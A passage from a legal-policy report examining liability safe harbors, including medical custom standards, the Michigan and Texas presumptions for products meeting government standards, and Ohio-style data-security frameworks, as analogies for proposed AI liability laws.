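Some of this may reflect where doctors choose to practice. *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply* sets out the theory that doctors move to places whose law favors the kind of medicine they trained in. An earlier presentation of that research, *Impact of National Medical Liability Standards on Local Access to Physician Services*, reported that the share of surgical specialists rose in regions that started with few, though the total number of doctors did not, and that regions that started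 with many kept them.

Whatever the mechanism, medical practice moved toward the legal benchmark. This supports the assumption in the example of five developers that people far from a benchmark based on others' conduct will move toward it. But convergence alone can't show whether patients were better off, since a state can converge by doing more of something useful or less of it.

### What happened to the quality of care

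Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied the quality of care directly, using hospital discharge records from 1979 to 2005. They divided the states by whether care had started out better or worse than the national average. A national standard required better care in states that started out below the average and allowed care to get worse in states that started out above it.

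The table gives their estimates of how five measures of poor care changed when a state adopted the national standard. A minus sign means care improved.

| Measure of poor care | Low-quality states, simplest estimate | Low-quality states, with controls and state trends | High-quality states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions, such as stroke | −7.6% | −9.0% | +5.2% |
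| Hospital stays that good outpatient care would have prevented | −47.4% | −22.3% | −1.4% |
| The same, counting only conditions where doctors have little choice about admission | −54.5% | −27.2% | −1.1% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −12.6% | −28.6% | −4.3% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −40.3% | −42.0% | +11% |

States with low-quality care improved on every measure, while states with high-quality care got worse on two, deaths and delivery complications. Most of the rise in deaths came before the law changed, so the rise in delivery complications is the only real sign that care got worse after the change.

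Some of the improvements look too large. On average over the period, a state's rate of preventable hospital stays differed from the national rate by 17 percent, so a 47 percent drop would more than close a typical gap. Frakes and Jena reply that the gaps were much wider in the early years and among the states with locality rules. Still, the estimated drop halves once they add controls. States that start with bad figures also tend to look better later by chance alone. Frakes and Jena found no sign of improvement before the law changed, which is reassuring, but their data start in 1979 and four of the fourteen adoptions came in 1980 or 1981, so there was hardly any earlier data to check for those four. In the abstract of the published article, Frakes and Jena (2016) are more cautious, writing only that quality "may improve" under higher standards and reporting no evidence of decline under lower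 ones.

If the direction is right, the benchmark improved those who were behind and left the leaders mostly unchanged, as in the scenario where only developers A and B move.

The leaders' behavior is the part least likely to carry over to AI. Doctors often earn more by doing more, so a doctor in a high-quality state had little to gain from cutting back. A developer that drops a safeguard saves its full cost and may release its model sooner. Frakes and Jena also suspect that doctors responded to the new standard mainly because they learned from it what good care was, and that doctors who had learned good habits kept them. The leading AI developers have had only a few years to form such habits.

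The lagging states' improvement also depended on better-performing states elsewhere. The law could hold a lagging state to the national average because the nation was large and no single state had much influence on that average. Frontier AI developers have no larger outside group to be compared with, so a law that measures them by industry practice is closer to the old locality rule, with the whole industry as one locality.

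### Why custom gave doctors little reason to improve

Frakes and Jena also explain how a benchmark based on custom can keep a profession from improving its care. Suppose patients have risk scores from 0 to 100, and a preventive treatment is worth its cost for everyone above 50. Doctors underestimate its benefits and give it only to patients above 70. Because the legal standard is based on what doctors do, it requires treatment only above 70. If a patient who scores 60 goes untreated and is harmed, the doctor is not liable.

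Under this rule, larger damages don't help, because a doctor who follows custom isn't liable. Liability can lead doctors to treat patients below 70 only if they fear that a court will misjudge the custom. A doctor with a patient at 68 might treat, in case a jury decides that the usual cutoff is 65. If the law instead set the cutoff at 50, doctors would have to treat a patient at 60 or pay for the harm.

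Nearly thirty states had caps on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce what a doctor's insurer pays without changing what the law expects of the doctor. If fear of liability were raising quality much, the caps should have lowered it. The estimated changes in the five quality measures ranged from a 2.2 percent improvement to a 0.8 percent decline, none of them statistically significant, and the data are hard to reconcile with a decline of more than about 7 percent on any measure. Other studies have mostly found similar results. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, discuss a review of 37 studies by Mello and colleagues, which concluded that greater exposure to liability was not associated with better care.

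Damages caps did little harm, but they weakened a form of liability that already deferred to custom. They can't show what would happen if a legislature used a safe harbor clause to replace ordinary negligence with deference to custom. Most doctors also carry insurance and fear the stress and embarrassment of a lawsuit more than the financial cost, which may be less true of companies.

The national standard replaced a local average with a larger one, so the underlying problem remained. If doctors everywhere undervalued a treatment, the national standard reflected the same error. Comparing states can't reveal this kind of lock-in, because every state shares it.

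### Safe harbors for following guidelines

Several states have tried to replace custom with a written standard by giving legal protection to doctors who follow approved clinical guidelines, which set out the recommended treatment for a condition. These programs closely resemble the AI bills that refer to published frameworks.

Maine ran the best-documented malpractice safe harbor. Under laws passed in 1990 and 1991, doctors in obstetrics and gynecology, anesthesiology, radiology and emergency medicine could opt in to a five-year project and use their compliance with designated guidelines as an affirmative defense. In *Medical Malpractice*, a report for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, Mello and Kachalia (2016) put the number of eligible doctors at about 100. Participation ranged from 58 percent among anesthesiologists to 90 percent among obstetricians and gynecologists. A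 committee mostly of physicians chose 22 guidelines from the national specialty associations and adapted some to local practice.

The guidelines covered only 3 to 4 percent of medical practice in the state. After five years, insurers had reported one claim in which a doctor used the defense, far too few to show any effect on lawsuits.

A federal health research agency also examined whether the project changed obstetric care, comparing Maine's doctors with their own earlier record and with doctors in Vermont and New Hampshire. Cesarean rates fell among the participants, but they fell as much or more elsewhere. Adherence to the guideline on fetal distress rose everywhere, but significantly more among participants, who also documented their compliance better. Nobody checked whether this improved outcomes for mothers or babies. Only one doctor in five reported changing anything, and many said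 they already followed the guidelines.

That last answer may explain most of the result. The committee took its guidelines from the profession's own associations, so the project gave many doctors a legal benefit for what they were already doing. Critics also blamed the project's limited success on guidelines that went out of date, and Maine had five years to update 22 of them. An AI standard would go out of date much faster.

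Programs in other states produced even less evidence. Florida began a similar project for cesarean sections in 1994, but only 20 percent of obstetricians joined, and by January 1998 no one was known to have used the defense. Minnesota made approved guidelines an absolute defense in 1992, let the program lapse, and now bars guidelines written by local review committees from malpractice trials. Kentucky still presumes that doctors who follow approved guidelines met the standard of care, but only for workplace injuries.

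Oregon studied guideline safe harbors before trying them. The Oregon Medical Liability Task Force (2010) recommended that policymakers support a federally funded project on the subject. Kachalia and colleagues published the resulting claims review in *Health Affairs* in 2014. They took 907 closed malpractice claims, which Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor* dates to 2002–2009, and asked how each would have ended if every guideline in a national database had carried legal protection.

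The protection would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in at most nine claims, less than 1 percent of the total. A relevant guideline existed in only about 15 percent of claims, roughly 136, and doctors had followed it in about half of those. Most of those doctors had won anyway. If patients could also have used the guidelines against doctors, 1.6 percent of the claims that ended without payment might have been paid.

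The possible effect on safety was larger. Following the guideline might have prevented the injury in about 4.5 percent of the claims, or some 40 patients, for example by giving a patient at high risk of blood clots a drug to prevent them. But a review of old files can't show whether legal protection would have persuaded those doctors to follow the guideline. They could already use it in their defense, because courts in every state admit guidelines as evidence.

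The protection also may not be worth much to a doctor. The Task Force cites studies from other states in which 97.5 to 98 percent of patients injured by medical negligence never filed a claim, so few doctors will change their habits in exchange for protection from claims.

Mello and Kachalia call the evidence too limited to decide for or against guideline safe harbors. They also mention the risk that medical societies would weaken their guidelines once they knew that courts would accept them as a defense. Maine's project was too small to test this. Industry employees on AI standards committees would be tempted to weaken their standards for the same reason.

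### The retreat from custom

Even in medicine, courts have sometimes refused to let custom set the legal standard, most famously in *Helling v. Carey* (Washington Supreme Court, 1974). Barbara Helling was 32 and had been seeing two ophthalmologists for about nine years when they first measured her eye pressure and found glaucoma, which had already destroyed much of her sight. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease. The court quoted Holmes's railroad opinion and Hand's tugboat opinion and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

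Helling v. Carey is a weaker application of Hand's reasoning than it first appears. At an assumed price of $10 a test, finding one patient like the plaintiff would cost about $250,000. That may well be worth paying to save someone's sight, but the court did not make that calculation. It heard from one nearly blind woman and not from the 24,999 other people who would have been tested without benefit. Choi says the custom rule exists to prevent this kind of second-guessing. Most other courts declined to follow the decision, and Washington's legislature tried to restore the professional standard the next year.

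Courts moved away from custom more quietly after that. Choi cites a 2000 article by the law professor Philip Peters, who argued that the custom standard "gradually is yielding" to ordinary reasonable care. In May 2024 the American Law Institute approved a restatement of medical malpractice law that goes in the same direction. Under it, a doctor owes the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers would regard as competent. Usual practice remains strong evidence of competence, but a jury may find that a common practice falls short. The restatement does not bind a state's courts until the state adopts it.

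The main reason for the change is that medicine now has far more research to judge a practice by, and common practice can lag years behind it. In Frakes and Jena's survey data, only 40 percent of people aged 50 to 75 had had a scope examination for colon cancer in the previous five years, as recommended in the guidelines they used. Some of the others had surely refused the test, but a rule based strictly on custom could excuse a doctor who never offered it, as long as enough other doctors didn't offer it either.

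Medicine has the longest experience of letting professional custom limit what the law can require, and it is giving up that rule while some legislators propose introducing it for AI. They could argue that AI today is more like medicine a century ago, with little settled science for courts to apply. Whether that is true depends on what AI developers do.

### Are AI modelers a profession?

Choi applies his three conditions to the people who build AI systems. He had argued earlier that ordinary software developers meet the conditions, because they write every line of a program for a purpose and the whole becomes too complex for any expert to judge with confidence. People who build modern AI models work differently. They choose a model structure, a learning algorithm and a few settings, and gather the training data. The training process then sets the connections inside the model automatically.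 If the result is poor, they change the settings or the data and try again.

Choi infers that AI work leaves less room for individual judgment than software does, because much of it reuses standard tools and existing datasets, and its errors are easier to measure. He therefore expects experts to agree on baseline standards, which software developers have never done. That agreement would count against treating AI modelers as a profession, because courts defer to custom when experts can't agree on what good work is. When experts do agree, a court can judge a developer against their standards under the ordinary rule of reasonable care.

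Choi accepts that AI will cause harm whatever its makers do, so it meets the condition that bad outcomes be unavoidable. In 2024 he doubted that it met the condition that society need it, since society could still manage without it. He compares AI to aviation, which the first Restatement of Torts classed as ultrahazardous in 1938 because aircraft were hard to control, could do serious damage and were not yet an essential means of transport. He therefore favors strict liability for AI for now. As society comes to depend on AI, he would apply the malpractice standard to the parts of the work that still rest on judgment and ordinary negligence to the rest.

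The argument about standardization seems weaker for frontier models than for the image classifiers and medical tools that earlier legal writers had in mind. An image classifier's error rate is easy to compute, but it is much harder to measure whether a general-purpose model would help someone build a weapon or behave differently when it is not being tested. Developers disagree about how to measure these things, so on those questions AI work is closer to Choi's description of an inexact art. The case for strict liability also weakens as more people and businesses rely on these systems.

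But even if frontier developers met all three conditions, the reasons for deferring to doctors would only partly apply to them. A doctor's mistake usually harms a patient who chose to be treated, while an AI model's failure can harm millions of people who never chose to use it. Hurwitz and Lu point out that AI engineers lack a self-policing profession. Choi would not accept this as a reason to deny them deference, because he does not think a profession needs licenses or a code of ethics. It may still be a reason to expect less from their customs, because doctors who fall below their profession's standard can lose their licenses, and AI developers currently don't need one.

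Under Choi's approach, a court would decide for each part of AI work whether it needs the legal protection doctors get, and would withdraw that protection once the science improved, as courts have already done with architects and engineers. A statutory affirmative defense for following industry practice would skip this inquiry and protect the whole industry at once, and only the legislature could withdraw the protection.

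## Michigan and Texas presumptions for products that meet government standards

Michigan's legislature gave drug makers a shield against product liability suits in 1995 and repealed it in 2023. In 2003, Texas adopted a milder protection for most products, a rebuttable presumption. Both protections depend on a government standard, so companies can gain if the government never raises it.

### The ordinary rule for products

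Both laws depart from section 4 of the 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Under section 4, a product that violates a safety rule is defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. Following the rule counts in the manufacturer's favor, but a jury may still find the product defective. Most of the courts in Hurwitz and Lu's survey likewise treated government rules as minimums. Federal law calls its vehicle standards minimums, and a carmaker that meets them can still be liable under state tort law.

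### Michigan's drug shield

Michigan gives compliance more weight than the Restatement does and gives violations less. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Product liability action; admissible evidence*, section 600.2946 of the state's laws, a court must presume that a manufacturer is not liable if the part of the product that caused the harm met the relevant government standards. Approval by the agency that reviews the product's safety has the same effect. The section gives no test for rebutting the presumption. It also provides that violating a standard does not create a presumption of negligence.

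A 1995 amendment, in force from March 28, 1996, gave drug makers much stronger protection. The Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 410* (2023), which repealed that protection, reprints the deleted text. A drug was "not defective or unreasonably dangerous", and its maker was not liable, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it and the drug and its label matched the approval. A patient could not argue that the FDA's requirements were too weak.

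The shield had three exceptions. It did not cover drugs sold after the FDA had ordered them off the market, or companies that had bribed FDA officials to get or keep an approval. It also did not cover a company that had intentionally withheld information it was legally required to give the FDA, but the patient had to prove both the withholding and that the FDA would otherwise have refused or withdrawn approval. In 2004 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, held in *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* that federal law overrode the withholding and bribery exceptions unless the federal government itself had found the wrongdoing.

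Supporters of the shield argued in 1995 that lawsuits took money away from research, held back newer and safer drugs and raised insurance premiums. According to Broaddus (2023), in *Product Liability Newsline*, opponents answered that Michigan had already capped some damages, that product cases were declining and that awards were not excessive.

Patients who had taken the diet drugs Redux and fen-phen challenged Michigan's law as an unconstitutional transfer of lawmaking power. They won in the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Judith H Robards v Joyce E Kaferle MD* (2001), but the state's Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003). It reasoned that the legislature had made the policy choice itself by deciding that an FDA-approved drug was safe enough to end the question of liability, and that the FDA was only making the finding it would have made anyway for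 its own purposes.

That reasoning fits the FDA, which has to rule on every new drug regardless of Michigan law. It is harder to apply to a private committee or certifier whose approval exists partly to give companies legal protection, as it might under an AI bill.

### What the shield changed

Defense lawyers credit the shield with the dismissal of hundreds of Michigan plaintiffs' claims in the national litigation over Taxotere, a chemotherapy drug, and over a class of heartburn drugs, according to Tucker Ellis' *Michigan Product Liability Law* (2024). The dismissals did not depend on whether the drugs were defective.

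The effect of Michigan's shield on drug safety would be hard to detect even in a careful study. Michigan has about 3 percent of the US population, so if a drug maker expected a side effect to cost it $1 billion in lawsuits nationwide, the shield would save it roughly $30 million. It would still have the other $970 million to consider when deciding how much to test. Patients in Michigan also took the same pills as patients in Ohio, so a comparison of the two states could find no difference even if a nationwide shield would make drugs more dangerous. One state's AI shield would be equally hard to evaluate, because developers generally release the same model everywhere.

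The Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 19* (2009), *MI SB0028* (2017) and *Senate Bill No. 457* (2019) would have ended the shield, but all three died in committee. Democrats sponsored all of them. The 2023 repeal bill passed in the party's first year of full control of the state government in four decades, and the repeal took effect on February 13, 2024.

Once Michigan's drug shield was gone, FDA approval fell under the state's general presumption, which already covered products that a safety agency had approved, so Michigan did not return to the Restatement's rule. Drug & Device Law Blog (2024) noted that courts had not yet tested how the general presumption works for drugs.

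### The Texas statute

Texas legislators passed section 82.008 of the Civil Practice and Remedies Code after finding that manufacturers were losing cases over products that met every federal safety standard. To get the presumption, a manufacturer must show that its product's design, formula or labeling complied with a mandatory federal standard that applied when it made the product and "governed the product risk" behind the injury. Voluntary standards and industry practice don't qualify. FindLaw's *Compliance with Government Standards* confirms that the section doesn't cover manufacturing flaws.

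The requirement about product risk can defeat the presumption, as it did in *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014). A car's airbag had failed to inflate, allegedly because of bad wiring. The car had passed the federal crash test, but the Texas Supreme Court refused the presumption because that test measures protection when the airbag inflates, not how often it fails to inflate. A developer that had complied with a general standard for managing AI risk would face the same objection if its model helped someone attack a bank, unless the standard covered that risk.

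A plaintiff can rebut the presumption in two ways. One is to show that the federal standard was "inadequate to protect the public" from unreasonable risks. The other is to show that the company withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's judgment of whether the standard was adequate. In either case, compliance becomes ordinary evidence again.

| Provision | Benchmark | Effect | How a plaintiff can overcome it |
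| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan, general | Government standard or agency approval | Rebuttable presumption | Statute gives no test |
| Michigan, drugs, 1996–2024 | FDA approval | Immunity | Bribery, or intentional withholding that changed the FDA's decision |
| Texas, general | Mandatory federal standard | Rebuttable presumption | Standard inadequate, or relevant information withheld |
| Texas, products needing federal approval | Federal approval | Rebuttable presumption | Approval process inadequate, or the maker withheld information connected to the injury |

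Michigan's exception for drugs applied only if the manufacturer intentionally withheld information. The general Texas ground for rebutting the presumption does not mention intent, and it applies even if the missing information would not have changed the standard.

### Toyota v. Reavis

In September 2016, a driver looked down for a second on a Dallas expressway and hit the Reavis family's stopped 2002 Lexus at more than 45 miles per hour. The two children, aged five and three, were in car seats behind their parents. The front seats bent backward, and the parents slid up them and struck the children with their heads. The parents had minor injuries, but both children suffered fractured skulls and brain damage. A jury awarded $242 million, including $144 million in punitive damages.

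Toyota relied on section 82.008 because the car met every federal standard, including one from 1967 on seat strength. In *Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc. v. Reavis* (Nowell, 2021), the Court of Appeals in Dallas held that the family had rebutted the presumption on both grounds. The 1967 standard requires a seat back to withstand 3,300 inch-pounds, and the jury watched videos of a lawn chair and a banquet chair passing the test. Toyota's expert agreed that the figure, taken in isolation, had proven inadequate. Every carmaker far exceeded it, Toyota by more than 600 percent, and Nowell thought jurors could infer that manufacturers considered it too low. The court held that the family needed to show only that one relevant standard was inadequate, rejecting Toyota's argument that they had to show this for all of them, including those for seat belts.

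The evidence for the other ground was weaker. In 2016 two US senators asked carmakers for data on collapsing seats. Toyota did not answer their specific questions and wrote instead about its "long and robust safety culture". The court let the jury treat this as misleading, partly because Toyota had admitted in 2014 to deceiving customers about an unrelated defect. The court also cited Toyota's lobbying and an internal document that listed delays to federal safety rules as a "win". Lobbying to delay a rule is different from hiding information about it, so the decision stretched the statute's wording.

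Schenck (2021), dissenting in *Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc. v. Reavis*, objected that a stiffer seat protects a child in the back but exposes the adult in front to more whiplash and spinal injury. Rear impacts account for only 2 to 3 percent of severe injuries or deaths, and the family had not shown that its proposed design would be safer overall. A jury that sees one badly injured child can easily miss such a trade-off, as the court in *Helling v. Carey* did with glaucoma tests.

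The appeals court upheld a judgment of about $194 million against Toyota Motor Corporation. Toyota then settled, and The Texas Lawbook reported that the terms were unknown. The Supreme Court of Texas, in its *Orders Pronounced January 7, 2022* (2022), vacated both lower courts' judgments and dismissed the case without considering the merits. It therefore never approved the Court of Appeals' reading of the statute.

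### A stricter test

The Texas Supreme Court interpreted the inadequacy ground two years later. Sarah Milburn, aged 23, was in the third row of a 2011 Honda Odyssey when a truck hit it. Her seat belt hung from the ceiling and had to latch at both hips, but someone had left one side detached, so only the shoulder strap held her. The crash left her quadriplegic. In tests her lawyers ran, 50 of 53 people buckled the detached belt wrongly. The trial court ordered Honda to pay almost $26 million.

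In *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn* (2024), the court threw out that judgment by seven to two. Lehrmann wrote for the majority that, because a federal rule expressly allowed the detachable belt, proof of a dangerous design could not by itself show that the rule was inadequate. Otherwise, the presumption would have no effect. A plaintiff could show inadequacy by proving that the regulator had ignored an important risk or considered only cost. A plaintiff who thinks the regulator weighed the factors wrongly generally needs a "comprehensive review" of them, usually by an expert on regulation. New technology or injury data might also show that the rule had become outdated by the time the company made the product. Milburn's experts had offered none of this evidence, and the court did not give her a new trial.

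Devine, dissenting in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, argued that the new hurdles turned a rebuttable presumption into a conclusive one. He pointed to Utah, where a plaintiff rebuts a similar presumption with the same evidence that proves the defect. The presumption there serves only to impress on jurors that compliance matters. Blacklock, concurring in the same case, called adequacy "a question of policy and politics" and would give a jury wide latitude to disagree with the regulator. He joined the majority because the jurors in this case had heard almost nothing about the costs and inconvenience the regulator had weighed.

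A fatal crash in Oklahoma, whose statute is nearly identical to the Texas one, shows how much the stricter test can matter. In January 2020 Hope Shaffer, aged 15, was in the back of a new Toyota Corolla during a driving lesson when another car hit it from behind. The seat in front of her collapsed, and the instructor's head struck hers and killed her. In *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants*, filed in her parents' appeal, Nix, Campbell and colleagues (2025) write that Toyota did not dispute that a jury could find the seat unreasonably dangerous, or that a safer one was feasible. Toyota relied on the 1967 standard, and a federal judge ruled in its favor in June 2025 without a trial.

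The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had written in 1998 that the standard "requires inadequate seat strength". Following the Texas decision, the judge held that this was not an admission that the standard failed the public as a whole. He also held that Toyota's refusal to answer the senators was not withholding, because only keeping information from an agency's rulemaking would count. The parents appealed to the Tenth Circuit, where Gupta Wessler's *Reply brief* (2026) continued the argument in April. This account of the ruling comes from the parents, but both holdings would sharply limit how plaintiffs can use the two grounds.

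### The incentive to keep an old standard

The seat standard has barely changed since 1967. The regulator, NHTSA, first proposed to strengthen it in 1974 and dropped a later attempt in 2004, saying it needed more research. In 2021 Congress ordered it to start again, but in July 2024 it published only an advance notice, the step before a proposed rule. The Texas presumption cannot have caused most of this delay, because the standard was already 36 years old when the presumption became law.

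A presumption can still give a manufacturer a reason to want such a delay to continue. Suppose a stronger seat would cost a carmaker $30 million a year and cut its expected payouts in seat-collapse suits from $50 million a year to $10 million. With no presumption, the carmaker installs the stronger seat, because its total annual cost falls from $50 million to $40 million. If meeting the old standard gives it complete protection, it can keep the weaker seat and pay nothing. A stricter standard would then cost it $30 million a year, so it could spend almost that much each year to prevent one and still save money.

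The inadequacy ground removes this incentive only if plaintiffs win on it often. If they rebut the presumption in one in five cases, the carmaker pays $10 million a year and still prefers the old standard. If they rebut it in more than three in five, the carmaker pays more than $30 million and would be better off under an updated standard, which would give it a new presumption. It would strengthen its seats without a new standard only if plaintiffs rebutted the presumption in more than three in four cases. The Honda decision makes the presumption harder to rebut, which makes an outdated standard more valuable to manufacturers.

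Carmakers now build seats much stronger than the old standard requires. The standard is 373 newton-meters, while modern seats reach about 2,500, according to NHTSA. Carmakers have other reasons to strengthen seats, such as customer demand, a separate federal rule on head restraints, and lawsuits in states without a presumption. Practice can therefore improve while a rule stays outdated, but a presumption tied to that rule protects even a company whose seats are far weaker than its rivals'.

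The inadequacy ground partly restores the pressure that careful firms put on others under Hand's rule. If most carmakers build seats seven times as strong as the law requires, a plaintiff can cite that fact as evidence that the standard is inadequate, as the Reavis family did. The pressure is weaker than in ordinary negligence because the plaintiff must discredit a federal rule as well as the defendant's choice.

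Under the other ground, a company that hides evidence against a standard to keep it in place risks losing the presumption. A company that reports what it knows keeps the presumption and may bring about a stricter rule. But a company that never studies the problem has nothing to withhold, so this ground does little to address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for risks.

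Under the Oklahoma judge's reading, withholding information counts only during an agency's rulemaking, so a company is safest when the agency has stopped working on the standard, as NHTSA did in 2004. An AI law that copied the Texas wording would have the same weakness unless it also required an agency to review the standard regularly and let the agency demand information from developers.

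## Ohio's data-security safe harbor and the laws that copied it

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defense against lawsuits over a data breach if it was following a recognized cybersecurity framework, a published set of recommendations for protecting information. The business has to keep up with each new version of its framework, whereas carmakers in Texas can rely on a seat standard that has barely changed since 1967. At least seven other states have since limited liability for breaches, and Colorado and Texas used Ohio's design in AI laws that refer to a NIST framework.

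### What a business must do in Ohio

A business of any size can qualify under the act (Ohio Revised Code, *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*) if it handles personal information. Banks, nonprofits, private colleges and state universities count as businesses. To get the defense, a business must write and follow a cybersecurity program that has administrative, technical and physical safeguards (such as staff training, encryption and locked server rooms) and reasonably conforms to a framework the act recognizes.

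A business can choose from six general frameworks or combine them. Three come from NIST, the best known being its Cybersecurity Framework. The others are the federal government's security requirements for cloud services, the ISO 27000 series, and the CIS Controls, a list of defenses from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. Hospitals, banks and others already subject to federal security rules can rely on those rules, but must conform to all of them. A business that takes payment cards can use the card industry's standard only together with one of the six.

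These documents have different requirements. The CIS Controls prescribe particular steps, such as keeping an inventory of devices. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework describes results and lets each organization decide how to reach them and how far to go. Under the main ISO standard, a company assesses its own risks and selects controls to match. A business that wants the defense as cheaply as possible will choose the least demanding framework.

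The act also requires the program to protect against anticipated threats. The program's scale must take account of the business's size and complexity, its activities, its resources, the sensitivity of its information, and the cost and availability of security tools. A dental practice and a national bank can therefore both qualify with very different programs.

Several of these factors resemble the terms in Hand's formula. The cost of tools corresponds to the burden of a precaution, and the sensitivity of the information is part of the loss. A customer whose data leaked could argue that the company left out a cheap tool that the sensitivity of its data called for. The court would have to consider much the same question as in an ordinary negligence case, except that the company would have the burden of proof. That makes Ohio's defense less of a ceiling than it first appears, and less certain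 for the company. The company could answer that the act only requires it to base its program on the five factors, so a written record of having considered them is enough.

The defense covers only tort claims alleging that poor security led to the breach. Customers can still sue for breach of contract, and regulators can still act. A business whose security program protects only "personal information" (broadly, a name combined with something like a Social Security or account number) has a defense only for breaches of that information. If the program also protects other identifying data, the defense covers breaches of that data too.

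The act doesn't penalize a business that has no program. *New Data Security Law* (2018), by the law firm Locke Lord, contrasts this with the approach of California's Attorney General, whose office had described the CIS Controls as a minimum and considered a company's security unreasonable if it failed to implement every control relevant to it. In Ohio, the same controls could be the most a business needed to implement.

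### Automatic updating

When a publisher revises a framework, a business that relies on it has one year from the publication date to conform to the new version. Legislators don't have to vote again. This is an improvement on Maine's medical guidelines, which the state itself had to revise.

The benchmark is still only as current as its publisher keeps it. NIST issued version 1.1 of its Cybersecurity Framework in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024. Ohio gives businesses a year to adopt a revision, so they could rely on the 2018 text until February 2025, almost seven years after its release. A business that combines frameworks can have longer, because if two or more of them change, the year runs from the latest revision. If one changes in January 2027 and another in December 2027, the business has until December 2028 to adopt both.

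Texas gives companies a year from a new version's publication to adopt it, or until the publisher's implementation date if that is later. The publisher therefore can't shorten the year, even for a change it considers urgent.

A year may be too long now that AI systems find security holes quickly. On November 13, 2026, Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, wrote in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* that the pace and scale of such discoveries had risen alarmingly over the previous six months. He was opposing a Senate proposal on telecommunications security that would limit technology firms' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them. Ohio's requirement to protect against anticipated threats helps somewhat, because a company that knows of a new kind of attack can't safely wait for the next edition of its framework.

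Automatic updating also gives the publisher power over the law. If NIST or a private body weakened its framework, the legal benchmark would weaken too, again without a vote. Michigan's Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for drugs because the FDA made its decisions for its own purposes, and NIST could say the same about its framework. Private publishers may have a greater interest in what the laws recognize. When Texas adopted its law, the Center for Internet Security's *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State* (2025) welcomed the state's recognition of its controls.

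Texas's *S.B. No. 2610* (Texas Legislature, 2025) also accepts "other similar frameworks or standards of the cybersecurity industry". An industry group could write a lenient framework and argue that it qualifies, and a court would have to decide what "similar" means. Ohio's closed list avoids this problem, but a better framework from a new publisher can't qualify there until the legislature adds it.

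### How other states changed the design

Nevada had a similar safe harbor before Ohio did. Since 2010, it has protected businesses from damages for a breach if they follow the payment card industry's security standard or, if they don't take cards, encrypt the personal data they send or move outside their own systems. The table draws mainly on *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), a comparison of the state laws by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

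| State | In force | What a business must do | What it is shielded from | Conduct that forfeits the shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nevada | 2010 | Follow the card standard or encrypt data | Damages | Gross negligence or intentional misconduct |
| Ohio | 2018 | Follow a framework | Tort claims | None listed |
| Utah | 2021 | Follow a framework | Any claim under Utah law over poor security, response or notice | Ignoring a known threat |
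| Connecticut | 2021 | Follow a framework | Punitive damages in tort | Gross negligence or willful conduct |
| Iowa | 2023 | Follow a framework | Tort claims | None listed |
| Tennessee | 2024 | Nothing specific | Class actions | Gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Nebraska | September 2025 | Nothing specific | Class actions | Gross negligence or willful conduct |
| Texas | September 2025 | Follow a framework; fewer than 250 employees | Punitive damages | None listed |
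| Oklahoma | January 2026 | Use reasonable safeguards and give notice of breaches | Civil penalties and claims under the state's breach law | None listed |

Utah's defense is the broadest of those that depend on a framework, because it also covers contract claims and complaints about late notice. A company loses the defense if it actually knew of a threat, didn't act within a reasonable time, and the threat then led to a breach. The exception makes sense, but like the Texas rule on withheld information, it gives a company no reason to look for threats.

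Iowa's law gives companies a better reason to put their breach risks in writing. According to the National Law Review, a company there must calculate the probable loss from a breach every year. In other states such a record could help a plaintiff, but in Iowa it helps the company qualify for a legal defense.

Connecticut and Texas protect companies only from punitive damages, which courts already tend to refuse when a defendant has met the relevant standards. Their laws probably do little to lower safety at careful companies, and they offer careless ones little reason to improve. *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, which would prefer stronger protection, calls the Texas version the weakest.

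Tennessee and Nebraska protect companies without requiring any particular security program. Their laws bar class actions but not individual suits, which can amount to near-immunity after a data breach. If a breach costs each of 200,000 people $40 in time and trouble, the total harm is $8 million, but hardly any lawyer will take a $40 case. A company with poor security keeps the protection unless it was grossly negligent. The laws therefore give companies no reason to adopt a security framework and remove one reason to spend on security.

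Oklahoma requires "reasonable safeguards", which is close to what negligence law already requires, so the affirmative defense adds little. The exemption from civil penalties is probably worth more.

### Lighter penalties under the health-privacy law

Congress used a milder version in January 2021, when it amended the law on enforcing HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. The Department of Health and Human Services must now consider whether a hospital, insurer or contractor had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous twelve months. If so, the department can reduce a fine, end an audit early or soften the terms of a settlement. It can't increase a fine because an organization lacked these practices. Recognized practices include standards developed under NIST's founding statute and guidelines that the department produced with the health industry, and the organization chooses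 which to follow.

The twelve-month requirement stops an organization from getting credit for a framework it adopted just after an attack or just before an expected audit. The amendment also leaves the decision with a regulator, which can still conclude the organization should have done more. In effect, compliance is evidence of care, the weakest form of protection, and a hospital can't know in advance how much it will help.

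Patients can't sue under HIPAA, so they sue under state law, which the amendment doesn't change. But an Ohio hospital that conforms to HIPAA's security rule can use that as an affirmative defense to those state claims. Ohio thus makes a federal minimum close to the most those claims can require of a hospital, while the federal government treats even practices that exceed the minimum only as a reason for leniency.

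### What the courts have done with it

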